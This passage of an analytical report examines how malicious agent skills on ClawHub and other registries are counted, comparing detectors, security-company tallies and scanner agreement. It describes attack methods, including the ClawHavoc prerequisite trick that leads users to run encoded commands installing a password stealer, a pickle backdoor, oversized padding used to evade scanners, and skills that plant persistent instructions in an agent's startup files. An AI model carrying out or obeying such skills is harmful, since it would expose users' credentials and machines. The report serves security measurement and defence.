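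*MaliciousSkillBench* does not count a skill as malicious if it was labeled in its source as only vulnerable, suspicious or dual-use. Reviewers of a new scan could use the same categories and publish the number of skills in each. Readers could then recalculate the result under their own definition of malicious. They can already do this for the 359 skills from Locate-and-Judge, but not for the 620 from MalSkills.

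### Attacks that the reviewers never see

Reviewers of flagged skills can remove false alarms, but they cannot find an attack that the detector missed. If their labels are right, the number of attacks they confirm is a minimum for the collection and could be far below the true number.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But they had found those skills by reviewing what Snyk's detectors flagged, so high recall was practically guaranteed. When Guo and colleagues tested Snyk Agent Scan, the company's scanner for skills, on 3,944 malicious skills from their own collection, it caught 28.7%. A language model had written most of those skills, so recall on real ClawHub malware could be quite different.

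Etteib and colleagues have better evidence about missed attacks. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge caught 11 (52%) when it passed five passages to the larger model, as in the large scan. The team attributes most misses to the larger model, which received the injected instruction but classified it as safe.

The overlap between the two methods in the large scan also gives a rough estimate. Full-text reading caught 59 of the 109 malicious skills that Locate-and-Judge found, or 54%. If it caught 54% of all malicious skills in the collection, its total of 81 implies that there were about 150:

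81 / (59 / 109) = 150

That would mean both methods missed about 19. The true number is probably higher, because both use the same larger model and will tend to miss the same attacks.

Results from ClawHub alone show that a confirmed count is hard to interpret without knowing what the detector missed. *From Instructions to Exploits* adds a fourth scan, of a 20 April snapshot, in which reviewers read the files alongside recordings of test runs.

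| Study | ClawHub skills | Flagged | Confirmed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 critical | 76 | 1.9% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 30,228 | 101 | 48 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 37,858 | 252 | 230 | 0.61% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 0.95% |

Some of the variation must come from differences between the collections. Two publishers account for 552 of the 627 skills in the April scan, so a snapshot without their skills would have a much lower rate. The detectors also look for different attacks, and Etteib and colleagues treat malicious code as largely outside their detector's scope. The confirmed counts alone are not enough to separate these effects.

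To find out what a detector missed, reviewers need to read some of the skills it did not flag. Wang and colleagues would have needed 500 person-hours to read the random sample of 3,000 discussed earlier, five times as long as for the 620. Even if none of the sample had been malicious, the collection could still have contained up to about 150 missed attacks. Reviewers would probably find more attacks per hour by reading skills that scored just below the detector's threshold, but this would not show how many remain among the rest.

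## Establishing intent from shared code, servers and accounts: security companies' scans of ClawHub

Analysts can search a registry for skills that share something with a known malicious skill, such as a server or a publisher, and find some of the attacks that a detector missed. Security companies did this on ClawHub in February 2026, after attackers uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills within a few days. Their counts of malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184, and the largest count is not simply an update of the smallest.

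### How one malicious skill leads to others

The security company Koi discovered the largest campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi (2026) describes skills that looked like ordinary tools, for example for summarising YouTube videos. Each SKILL.md had a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, the attack worked as follows:

1. The skill linked to a page on a public text-sharing site.
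2. The page told the user to paste a command into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking web address, but its working part was encoded so that people could not easily read it.
3. The encoded part downloaded a script from the attackers' server and ran it.
4. The script downloaded a program from the same server, removed the marker that makes macOS check downloaded files, and started the program.
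5. The program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Windows users got a link to a zip file on GitHub, with a password that kept antivirus software from looking inside.

Koi's analysts also fetched the program and established what it does; the instructions alone would not have proved malice. Ordinary antivirus software helped little because the skills contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. No antivirus engine had flagged the one VirusTotal examined most closely, a finance skill.

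Once analysts have traced one attack, they can search the registry for four kinds of link:

| Shared feature | Example from ClawHub | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payload | Skills that install the same password stealer | Several groups can buy the same malware |
| Server | Skills that download from the same IP address | Attackers also use public services that honest developers use |
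| Publisher | 314 skills from the account hightower6eu, all malicious | An account can also hold harmless skills, or have a previous owner |
| Template | The same "Prerequisites" section under many names | Other attackers can copy the text |

A shared payload can show that two skills are malicious without showing that one group made both. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which its developers rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a program from the same server as probably a new strain of another stealer, NovaStealer. The disagreement hardly matters for establishing intent, since an honest developer has no reason to distribute either one.

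A server that only the attackers control is much stronger evidence of a common origin than a public service such as GitHub or a text-sharing site, unless the skills also use the same account or page on that service. A server's address can also suggest that a skill is not part of an attack. ESET, another security company, found "debugging helper" skills that tried to give a machine on the local network remote control of the computer, which looked more like laboratory testing. But the same skills also ran scripts that stole login keys and installed a cryptocurrency miner, so the address alone would have been a poor reason to clear them.

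Linking skills by publisher can wrongly implicate harmless ones. OpenSourceMalware attributes two malicious skills to the account danman60, but its detailed table lists only two skills from that account and marks one of them, tesla-skill, as not malicious. The table also marks two skills from other accounts as not malicious. PolySwarm, a malware-detection company, adds that attackers may not have controlled every ClawHavoc account from the start. If they took over an existing account, its older skills could be legitimate.

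If a skill reuses the template of a known attack, that is good evidence that it is malicious but weak evidence of who wrote it. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two skills for users of the trading site TradingView that had the same kind of prerequisite, text-sharing page and encoded command as ClawHavoc, but the server was new and the stealer differed from Atomic Stealer. Unit 42 still used a heading that describes the skills as distributing the "ClawHavoc payload". The original attackers may have changed their tools, but by then anyone could have copied the method from Koi's report.

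The size of a campaign therefore depends on which links researchers count. Koi excluded three skills from ClawHavoc because they used a different fake program, AuthTool. But the Mac version of that attack downloaded its malware from the ClawHavoc server, so OpenSourceMalware groups the two waves together. It also connects two of the publishers, zaycv and aslaep123, because one marked the other's projects as favourites and its skills downloaded files from the other's GitHub account. The downloads are stronger evidence, but not proof, since any skill can download a public file.

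### Who counted 341, 824 and 1,184?

Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, found 341 malicious ones, and attributed 335 of those to ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent took part in the audit, and Koi says its researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi does not explain how the audit cleared the other 2,516 skills, so 341 is best read as a minimum.

The count is 11.9% of the registry. Studies that relied on human review found far smaller shares, from 0.1% to Snyk's 1.9%. One reason for the difference is when the registry was crawled. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by a Chinese antivirus company's emergency response team, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January 2026, the start of mass uploads to 31 January and Koi's disclosure to 1 February. A crawl a week before the disclosure would have found none of these skills.

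Copying is another reason. Koi's published list contains 323 names made from 15 base names with random five-character endings, such as solana-07bcb and solana-1fuhx. If skills with the same base name are near-copies and the harmless skills contain no duplicates, counting each base name once would reduce the 341 malicious skills to about 34, or 1.3% of the registry. In that case, the 11.9% mostly measures how many copies the attackers uploaded.

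Other companies soon published higher totals:

| Date in 2026 | Source | What the source counted | Malicious | Registry size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | Koi | Skills on ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | Skills from seven accounts | 386 | Not given |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's upload history, from 12 accounts | 1,184 | Not given for the full history |
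| 16 February | Koi | Malicious skills found in continued scans | 824 | Over 10,700 |

Antiy CERT published its count of 1,184 eleven days before Koi published its count of 824, so the figures 341, 824 and 1,184 do not show successive stages of a growing campaign. Antiy CERT searched the upload history, which includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It may also have counted several versions of one skill separately. It attributes 14 packages to the account aslaep123, while OpenSourceMalware names only five skills from that account.

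Some of the difference comes from accounts that OpenSourceMalware did not include, such as sakaen736jih, with 390 packages, and moonshine-100rze, with 60. Antiy CERT also attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, while OpenSourceMalware attributes 354 skills to that account. Together, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih account for 90% of the 1,184 packages.

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages includes those from the publishers of rankaj and better-polymarket, two skills that Koi had treated as attacks separate from ClawHavoc. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* later attributes all 1,184 to ClawHavoc and describes the 12 accounts as compromised. The extra packages change the total very little, but a reader could easily conclude that researchers had traced every package to a single group. Antiy CERT does not claim this, and writes that the relationships among the attackers need further analysis.

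Only Koi's two counts come with a registry size that could be used to calculate a percentage. The 824 would be 7.7% of 10,700, but Koi describes it as growth from the original 341, many of which ClawHub had probably removed by then, so the 824 probably includes skills that the registry total does not. This mismatch would be much larger with Antiy CERT's figures. Antiy CERT reports that 3,498 skills remained on ClawHub after the clean-up, but only 60 of the 1,184 malicious packages were still accessible, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would give a misleading 34%.

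### Attacks with nothing to link them to

Searching for shared features works well when attackers upload hundreds of copies. It is much less effective against an attacker who writes one skill, uses a new account and sends the data to a new address. For example, rankaj, a skill Koi reported, fetches the weather as advertised, but it also reads the file where OpenClaw users keep their API keys and sends the contents to a public service for receiving web requests. A search for the ClawHavoc server, publishers or template would not find it.

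Analysts can still establish intent in such a case by reading the code, because a weather tool has no use for those keys. Another of Koi's separate cases, better-polymarket, is a tool that checks odds on a prediction market. In its more than 460 lines of mostly working code, VirusTotal found a function called warmup that leads to a hidden command. The command lets the attacker control the computer remotely, and it runs even if the agent only opens the script's help message. Koi found the same backdoor in one other skill, so the shared server helped a little, but someone had to find the first backdoor another way.

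VirusTotal's tool for this is Code Insight, which has the language model Gemini 3 Flash summarise what a skill does. By 2 February it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal distinguishes skills that are merely careless from those that are intentionally malicious, but it gives the malicious total only as "hundreds". Its examples also include skills whose purpose is less clear than theft:

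- evilweather shows the weather, then adds its author's login key to the computer so that the author can get in later. VirusTotal calls it a proof of concept, although it would let a real person into a real machine.
- wake-up tells agents to recruit other agents and to check a website for new instructions every four hours. VirusTotal thinks it may be an art project.
- devinism calls itself a harmless "memetic virus" and copies its text into files that the agent reads at every start, so deleting the skill may not remove its influence.

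All three could cause harm, but analysts can't label any of them malicious by linking it to a known campaign. The last two also contain no conventional malware, so how analysts classify them depends on whether they count unwanted changes to the agent's behaviour as an attack.

Without a link to known malware, a company may also hesitate to call a suspicious skill malicious. Lakera, which sells AI security software, found that a skill called weak-accept sends the login details for a research website to a bare IP address. Lakera lists the skill as high-risk but not as confirmed malware. That seems fair if nobody knows who runs the server, but the skill could still be stealing passwords.

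### What later scans of ClawHub found

Lakera collected 4,310 skills and analysed 221 in depth. It tied 44 to ClawHavoc, mainly because those skills decoded a hidden command, ran it and fetched more code from the attackers' server. The 44 are 20% of the skills analysed and 1% of those collected, but neither figure is a good estimate of how common malware is in the registry. Lakera does not explain how it chose the 221, and if it started with suspicious skills, the 20% is much too high. The 1% would be correct only if the other 4,089 contained no malware.

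Lakera also reports command injection patterns, or code that could let an outsider's text run as a command, in 96 of the 221 analysed skills (43.4%). It found that 155 of the 221 (70.1%) asked for more access to online accounts than they needed. Lakera does not present these weaknesses as signs of malice. Its summary gives the percentages without a denominator, so readers may take them for shares of all 4,310 skills.

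In April 2026, Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, scanned nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills with its own scanner, AIG. Tencent warns that more covert attacks have replaced the ClawHavoc skills, but does not say in its text how many malicious skills it found. Its percentages also imply totals smaller than 50,000. Tencent reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, declare network access, which implies a total of about 37,300. It reports that 5,422 skills, or 12.9%, come from the 20 most active developers, which implies about 42,000. Perhaps some skills lacked the information needed for each calculation.

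Tencent also looked for linked publishers. Three accounts with nearly the same name, bytesagain, bytesagain1 and bytesagain3, had published a total of 551 skills, and they took turns posting. Another account had published 955 skills in three months, or more than ten a day. Tencent reasonably concludes that someone was producing skills from templates in bulk. Bulk production is not evidence of malice unless at least one of the skills is harmful, because a company that automatically writes a skill for every web service it supports would show the same pattern.

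The scan found a skill with a backdoor that had passed ClawHub's checks. The skill was presented as a way to restore the state of a distributed computer system. Its script downloaded data from a server, decoded it and loaded it with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so whoever controlled the server could run anything on the user's computer. The server no longer responded, so Tencent built a simulated one to demonstrate the attack. The demonstration proves what the skill could do, but nobody recorded what the real server sent. The script is named poc.py, and "poc" usually stands for proof of concept, so a researcher testing ClawHub's defences could have uploaded it.

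Of the five unblocked skills in Unit 42's review of February to May 2026, two were the TradingView skills. The others were:

- omnicogg, which used the ClawHavoc server and hid its command in a file with 22 MB of padding, too large for many scanners to read
- money-radar, a financial adviser that sent users to products through links that earned its publisher commission
- letssendit, which had agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token while its operator bought in first at the lowest price.

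The security company JFrog had disclosed omnicogg in March, but it was still available in mid-May. A search for the known server address could have found the skill if the scanner opened the oversized file. The last two skills installed no malware. Unit 42 linked money-radar to a web domain from earlier attacks, but its argument relies mainly on what the skill did. Unit 42 does not discuss whether users were told about the commissions, which would affect whether the skill was deceptive or just biased.

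Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined. The five it describes could be all it found in the whole registry or the most interesting cases from a small search, so the number is weak evidence of how well ClawHub's screening works.

By October, VirusTotal had a much larger collection. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that the company analysed 35,878 submitted skills for the third part of its series. Submissions are not a random sample of a registry. People may submit a skill because it looks suspicious, a registry may submit everything it publishes, and an attacker may submit a skill to see whether it raises an alert. The share of malicious skills in such a collection depends on who submits and how often, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share in a registry.

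Two other companies' totals are hard to compare with the February counts. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and flagged more than 3,000 (roughly 0.3%) as malicious and about 25,000 more as suspicious. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count of more than 575 by the security company Acronis, but not how many skills Acronis had examined. The difference between this count and Antiy CERT's higher total from nine months earlier does not show that malware had become less common.

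Attackers can also keep the harmful text out of the skill. PolySwarm describes a shift from malicious skills to instructions posted as comments on ClawHub. A scan that downloads only the skill files would miss those comments, even if it had a complete list of known servers and templates.

### Which of these numbers can others check?

Most of these companies sell security products, and several promote one in the same report, so they benefit when skills look dangerous. Unit 42's parent company now lists a product from Koi among its own, so Koi's and Unit 42's accounts of ClawHavoc are not fully independent. These commercial interests are a good reason to prefer counts that outsiders can reproduce, though they don't make the other counts wrong.

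Koi's count of 341 is the easiest to check because the report names every skill, although it lists 336 under ClawHavoc instead of 335. OpenSourceMalware separately lists 28 skills whose names combine "auto-updater" with a random ending, including all 26 such names on Koi's list. This overlap is good evidence that both companies found the same uploads, but it does not show whether Koi was right about the skills it considered harmless.

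The later count of 824 is harder to verify because Koi added the new findings to Clawdex, its tool for looking up skills, instead of listing them in the report. Antiy CERT gives a number for each of its 12 accounts, and these add up to its total of 1,184. OpenSourceMalware points to a public GitHub repository that held copies of ClawHub's skills, so someone with its full history could try to repeat the count. They would first have to decide whether two versions of a skill count as one package or two.

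Unit 42 publishes file hashes and server addresses, which let others confirm they have the same files. Lakera offers a public dashboard but warns that its results may change as the analysis continues, so a dated copy would help anyone citing the 44 skills. Tencent's central claim, that more covert attacks have replaced the first wave, is the hardest to assess. Tencent describes one of these more covert skills in detail but gives no total or list, so readers cannot tell how many others there are.

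## Comparing scanners and adding repository context

Security companies' totals for ClawHub are hard to compare because each company scanned a different collection on a different date. Running several scanners on the same skills removes those differences. It can also cast doubt on a claim about how common malicious skills are, even if nobody knows which skills are malicious.

### Testing a claim without known answers

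Suppose two scanners look for malicious skills in a registry of 100. Scanner A flags 10 skills, scanner B flags 20, and 5 skills are on both lists. Overlap is the number of skills that both scanners flag, divided by the number that at least one of them flags:

overlap = 5 / (10 + 20 − 5) = 20%

The two scanners disagree on 20 skills. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one scanner has made 10 or more mistakes. This is true regardless of which skills are malicious.

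Two scanners that flag mostly the same skills may be making the same mistakes, as they would if both flagged every skill that reads an API key. Scanners that look for different properties can flag different skills without either being wrong, since a skill can contain no malware and still take far more access than it needs.

Overlap also cannot reach 100% when one scanner flags more skills than the other. Even if B had flagged all 10 of A's skills, the overlap would have been 10 / 20, or 50%.

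### Three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* compares three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills, collected on 31 May 2026. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, whose teams built and operate ClawHub's checks. One of the scanners, SkillSpector, is NVIDIA's own.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
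| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| ClawHub's static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, using rules and a language model | 32,856 | 48.71% |

A skill counts as flagged if the scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%), but all three flagged only 468 (0.69%). Most of the flagged skills (81.9%) had a flag from just one scanner, usually SkillSpector. OpenClaw had expected the scanners' results to mostly overlap.

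The next table compares the scanners in pairs. The chance and maximum figures follow from the number of skills that each scanner flagged.

| Pair | Both flagged | Expected by chance | Overlap | Maximum overlap | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |

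The paper emphasises that no pair has an overlap above 10.4% or a kappa above 0.082. These low figures are less striking for the two pairs that include SkillSpector, because it flags far more skills than the other scanners. Its overlap with static analysis could not have exceeded 13.5%, and their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.14. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, well above the 49% expected by chance given that it flags about half the registry.

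Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is more informative because they flag similar numbers of skills. Their overlap could have been as high as 84.9%, but it was 6.5%. They agree on 87% of skills, mainly because both leave most skills unflagged.

VirusTotal and SkillSpector give different verdicts on 31,509 skills. This would mean that one of them was wrong about at least 15,755 skills, or 23% of the snapshot, only if both were meant to detect malware. SkillSpector is meant to issue advisories about how much damage a skill could do, and its most common category concerns access beyond what the skill needs. The 48.71% is therefore closer to the results of the earlier surveys of risky capabilities than to a malware rate.

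### What ClawHub's own verdicts mean

ClawHub combines the scanners' results into one verdict for each skill. In the May snapshot, it rated 41,743 skills (61.9%) as clean, 25,504 (37.8%) as suspicious and 206 (0.3%) as malicious.

A language model issued these verdicts, and in 99.6% of cases it was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawScan, the system that runs the model, gives it the output of the three scanners along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The verdicts are a poor standard for judging the scanners because a scanner's alert can influence the verdict that seems to confirm it. *ClawHub Security Signals* acknowledges this problem and calls the verdicts "silver" labels, meaning automated labels that no person has confirmed. Some skills in the dataset have human labels, but the team has not released them.

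On the dataset's page, "suspicious" means that a user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label manages a film collection. ClawScan's summary describes it as not malicious but worth reviewing because it can delete media files. Another, a controller for Roku televisions, comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer and has poorly documented ways to receive commands.

Clean verdicts can also rest on little evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* includes a documentation skill that ClawScan rated clean, with low confidence, after finding no evidence of harm. ClawScan also reported that the skill's files were missing from its workspace, so it could not read them.

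Even the "malicious" label is broader than this report's definition of confirmed malicious. One of the 206 skills automates a web browser and openly promotes ways around bot detection. A registry may reasonably refuse to host it, but it does not necessarily harm the person who installs it. The 0.3% rate is close to those human reviewers found in other collections, but the similarity does not validate it, because the verdicts come from a different process and cover different kinds of behaviour.

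Hu and colleagues used ClawHub's labels directly and found that more than 30% of the 26,502 skills in their March crawl were labeled suspicious or malicious. Only about 600 of the more than 9,000 suspicious skills had a label for the specific risk. For the rest, researchers cannot tell from the label whether the warning concerns theft, careless code or broad access.

Many of the publishers with the largest number of risky skills were companies or organisations that did not appear to be attacking anyone. Publishers with more skills also had more risky ones, as one would expect if the label mostly reflects what skills can do. The share of suspicious skills stayed fairly steady as the registry grew. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an unresolved security problem, but the share would also stay steady if the label mainly reflects ordinary features such as running commands and calling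 web services.

They also trained 12 conventional classifiers to predict ClawHub's label from the files and descriptions that authors submit. The best one was right 72.62% of the time on a test set where half the skills were suspicious, compared with about 50% for guessing. ClawHub's labels are therefore partly predictable when a skill first appears. However, the classifier learned to reproduce the registry's judgements, including any mistakes, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it detects malicious skills.

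When the team removed each skill's short summary from the input, accuracy rose from 72.62% to 72.84%, a difference of about 5 of the 2,202 test skills. Chance could easily explain a difference this small, so it is weak evidence for the team's suggestion that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries that mislead the classifier.

The classifier might also do worse on another registry. *MaliciousSkillBench* includes a text classifier that scored well when the training and test skills came from a random split of the dataset. On skills from sources not in its training data, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

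### Did SkillSpector miss most of the malicious skills?

According to *ClawHub Security Signals*, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills with a suspicious verdict but only 14 (6.8%) of the 206 with a malicious verdict. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. The paper's explanation is that antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and declared capabilities. On its blog, OpenClaw cites the same contrast as evidence that the scanners cover different risks.

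A simpler explanation is that SkillSpector never examined most of these skills. The copy of *ClawHub Security Signals* on OpenClaw's website states that 192 of the 206 have "no SkillSpector result at all". Another version of the paper changes this to "no SkillSpector issues", which could also describe skills that SkillSpector examined and cleared.

The published numbers suggest that results are missing. The 14 flagged skills and the 192 without issues make up all 206, so if SkillSpector examined the 192, it found no issues in any of them, not even minor ones. That would be odd, because SkillSpector often reports minor issues in skills that it clears. Of the 24 example skills on the dataset's page, SkillSpector cleared 14, and 8 of those 14 have at least one issue.

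SkillSpector therefore appears to have flagged all 14 of the malicious skills it examined. Fourteen skills are too few to estimate its recall reliably, and they may not be typical of the 206. The 6.8% figure does not measure recall, because SkillSpector did not scan most of the 206 skills.

Missing results are much more common among the malicious skills than in the whole dataset, where SkillSpector lacks results for only 1,231 skills, or 1.8%. The order of the checks may explain this. OpenClaw says it uses VirusTotal to flag skills with known malware and automatically ban their publishers, so ClawHub may have blocked many of the 192 before SkillSpector scanned them. If so, the same procedure would help explain why VirusTotal had flagged so many of the skills with malicious verdicts.

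The paper reports that 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts had no alert from any scanner, but because of the missing scans, only two scanners had checked most of these skills. The paper argues that the evidence for these verdicts must lie elsewhere, such as in the skill's origin. That may be true, but the missing scans could also explain the lack of alerts.

The dataset counts a missing result as "not flagged". This hardly changes the overall rates, because each scanner covers about 98% of the skills, but it produces a badly misleading figure for a small group in which nearly all the results are missing. Published scans should distinguish skills that a scanner cleared from skills that it did not examine.

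### Flag rates from 3.79% to 41.93%

Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners on two registries as part of their March study of 238,180 skills. They collected the scan results that ClawHub and skills.sh publish, then ran Cisco's skill-scanner and their own analysis using GPT-5.3.

| Registry | Scanner | Skills scanned | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | OpenClaw's scanner | 14,244 | 41.93% |
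| ClawHub | GPT-5.3 analysis | 16,424 | 38.8% |
| ClawHub | VirusTotal | 12,213 | 36.20% |
| ClawHub | Cisco | 16,745 | 16.74% |
| skills.sh | GPT-5.3 analysis | about 52,600 | 27.28% |
| skills.sh | Cisco | about 52,600 | 14.04% |
| skills.sh | Agent Trust Hub | 62,163 | 13.76% |
| skills.sh | Snyk | 46,414 | 7.69% |
| skills.sh | Socket | 56,695 | 3.79% |

The team ran two of these scanners on both registries, which helps separate the effect of the scanner from that of the registry. Cisco's rate was 1.2 times as high on ClawHub as on skills.sh, and the GPT-5.3 rate was 1.4 times as high. On skills.sh alone, the highest scanner rate was seven times the lowest, so the choice of scanner affects the rate much more than the choice between these two registries.

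According to the abstract, marketplace scanners classify an even higher share of skills as malicious, up to 46.8%. This rate, for ClawHub, exceeds that of either built-in scanner, so it probably includes every skill that at least one of them flagged. The body of the paper more accurately calls these skills "suspicious".

Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. The share that counts as dangerous depends on how many of them must agree:

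| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least 2 | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least 3 | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least 4 | 201 | 0.7% |
| All 5 | 33 | 0.12% |

A study could report 31% or 0.12% from the same scanner results for the same skills, depending on whether it counts skills flagged by any of the five scanners or only those flagged by all five. The figures differ by a factor of more than 250, and neither is an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The higher figure includes every scanner's false alarms, while the lower one excludes any attack that even one scanner misses.

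Only 33 skills were flagged by all five scanners, but that is more than chance would produce. If the scanners had spread their 11,747 total flags independently, they would probably not have all flagged even one skill in common, so some features of a skill raise alerts in all five. Those features could be signs of malice or ordinary ones, such as commands that download and run a script.

Agreement between scanners can also change quickly. In March, Hu and colleagues found that ClawHub's language model rated as benign about 20% of the skills VirusTotal had flagged, so the two agreed on the other 80%. Combined with the flag rates reported by Holzbauer and colleagues, this implies an overlap of roughly 59%. By the end of May, VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub had fallen from 36.20% to 7.75%, and its overlap with ClawScan's suspicious and malicious verdicts was about 12%. Such a large, rapid fall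 suggests that VirusTotal's method or ClawHub's interpretation of its results had changed, although the registry had also grown a great deal.

The share flagged also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. On skills.sh, the registry's own scanners flagged 19.29% of skills, but 45.89% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. A repository with many skills has more chances to contain a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, about 40% of repositories with ten harmless skills will have at least one alert.

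### Do the scanners look for different things, or are the alerts false?

The two main explanations for low agreement are that the scanners inspect different things and that some of them are faulty. OpenClaw favours the first, and says it does not believe the results point to a problem with any of the scanners. For example, a virus scanner should not flag a skill that lets an agent delete a production database, because the skill contains no malware, but a scanner for excessive permissions should.

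This is partly right, but the scanners' roles overlap more than *ClawHub Security Signals* suggests. Its clearest evidence was the apparent contrast between scanners on malicious skills, which mostly comes from missing scans. VirusTotal also flags skills that antivirus engines do not. It rated 3 of the 24 example skills on the dataset's page suspicious although no engine had flagged them, and none of the 3 has bundled files in the dataset. These ratings probably come from VirusTotal's language model, which reads a skill's text much as SkillSpector does.

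Holzbauer and colleagues favour the other explanation, that many alerts are false, and some of their results support it. The registry's scanners flagged 21.44% of the skills.sh skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, slightly more than the 19.29% for all skills. If alerts were a good sign of malice, scanners should flag well-known projects much less often than obscure ones. Popular projects may have more complex skills, and their skills can have real weaknesses, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of these skills are malicious.

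Kassis and colleagues, who maintain the library of scientific skills discussed earlier, give an example of how false alarms accumulate. Besides its alerts on individual skills, their scanner raised 449 findings against groups of skills. They report that one of these findings covers nearly every skill that reads data, as part of a possible chain for passing data along. However, the maintainers confirmed that one data exfiltration finding was genuine and fixed the problem.

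People can test the two explanations by reading the flagged skills. They should find a real concern behind most alerts if the scanners are accurate but look for different things, and behind very few if most alerts are false. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports such a test on ClawHub, using VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model scanner. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, and all three flagged only 446.

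Two people with experience in software security read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a much lower bar than malice. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came:

| Scanner | Flags that reviewers supported | Skills of concern that the scanner flagged |
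| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

Both explanations are partly right. Even by this generous standard, reviewers rejected between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags, but they supported the rest. Each scanner also missed many skills that concerned the reviewers, who would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

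These results may not apply to the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang used only the 276 skills whose current version matched a copy archived in March, so that the reviewers and the scanners saw the same files. Skills that change often may produce different results. The test is also weak evidence about malware, since a skill could deserve review because of a careless privacy setting.

Other tests suggest that scanners with fewer false alarms often miss more attacks. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, the scanners with very few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills, and the more sensitive one flagged many harmless skills.

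A scanner's results also depend on the language model it uses. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes running Tencent's scanner with several models on 5,520 test cases. The strongest models missed almost nothing, but the false positive rate varied considerably between models. The same team developed the scanner and the test, so the high recall may not carry over to unfamiliar skills. Even so, readers can learn little from a published flag rate unless they know which model the scanner used.

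When scanners disagree about a skill, the flag may indicate excessive permissions or be a false alarm. Neither should count towards the prevalence of malware. Adding another scanner and counting every skill with an alert can therefore raise the reported rate without finding any more malicious skills.

### Checking a flagged skill against its repository

A scanner usually examines a skill by itself, but many skills belong to larger software projects. A skill that reads cloud credentials and runs commands looks alarming alone. It looks much less alarming in the repository of a cloud deployment tool whose documentation describes the same steps. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this context could explain the alerts:

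1. They selected skills that had a high or critical alert from Cisco's scanner and a risk score above 3 from their GPT-5.3 analysis. This gave 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository.
2. They excluded ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to check, and skills located at the top level of a repository.
3. They drew a random sample of 3,000 combinations and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
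4. A language model compared each skill with its repository. It judged whether they dealt with the same subject, whether the code was similar, whether the README file supported the skill and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
5. They combined this assessment, with a weight of 70%, and a score for the repository's size, age, activity and popularity, with a weight of 30%.

About 72% of the skills at least moderately matched the subject of their repository. After the check, only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

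The 0.52% is a share of cases that two scanners had already flagged, but readers may easily take it for a share of all skills because the abstract gives it shortly after the total of 238,180 skills. It leaves out any malicious skills that the scanners missed. It also excludes ClawHub, which had the highest flag rates in the study and was the target of the ClawHavoc campaign, so it cannot show whether the 41.93% of skills that OpenClaw's scanner flagged there are mostly harmless.

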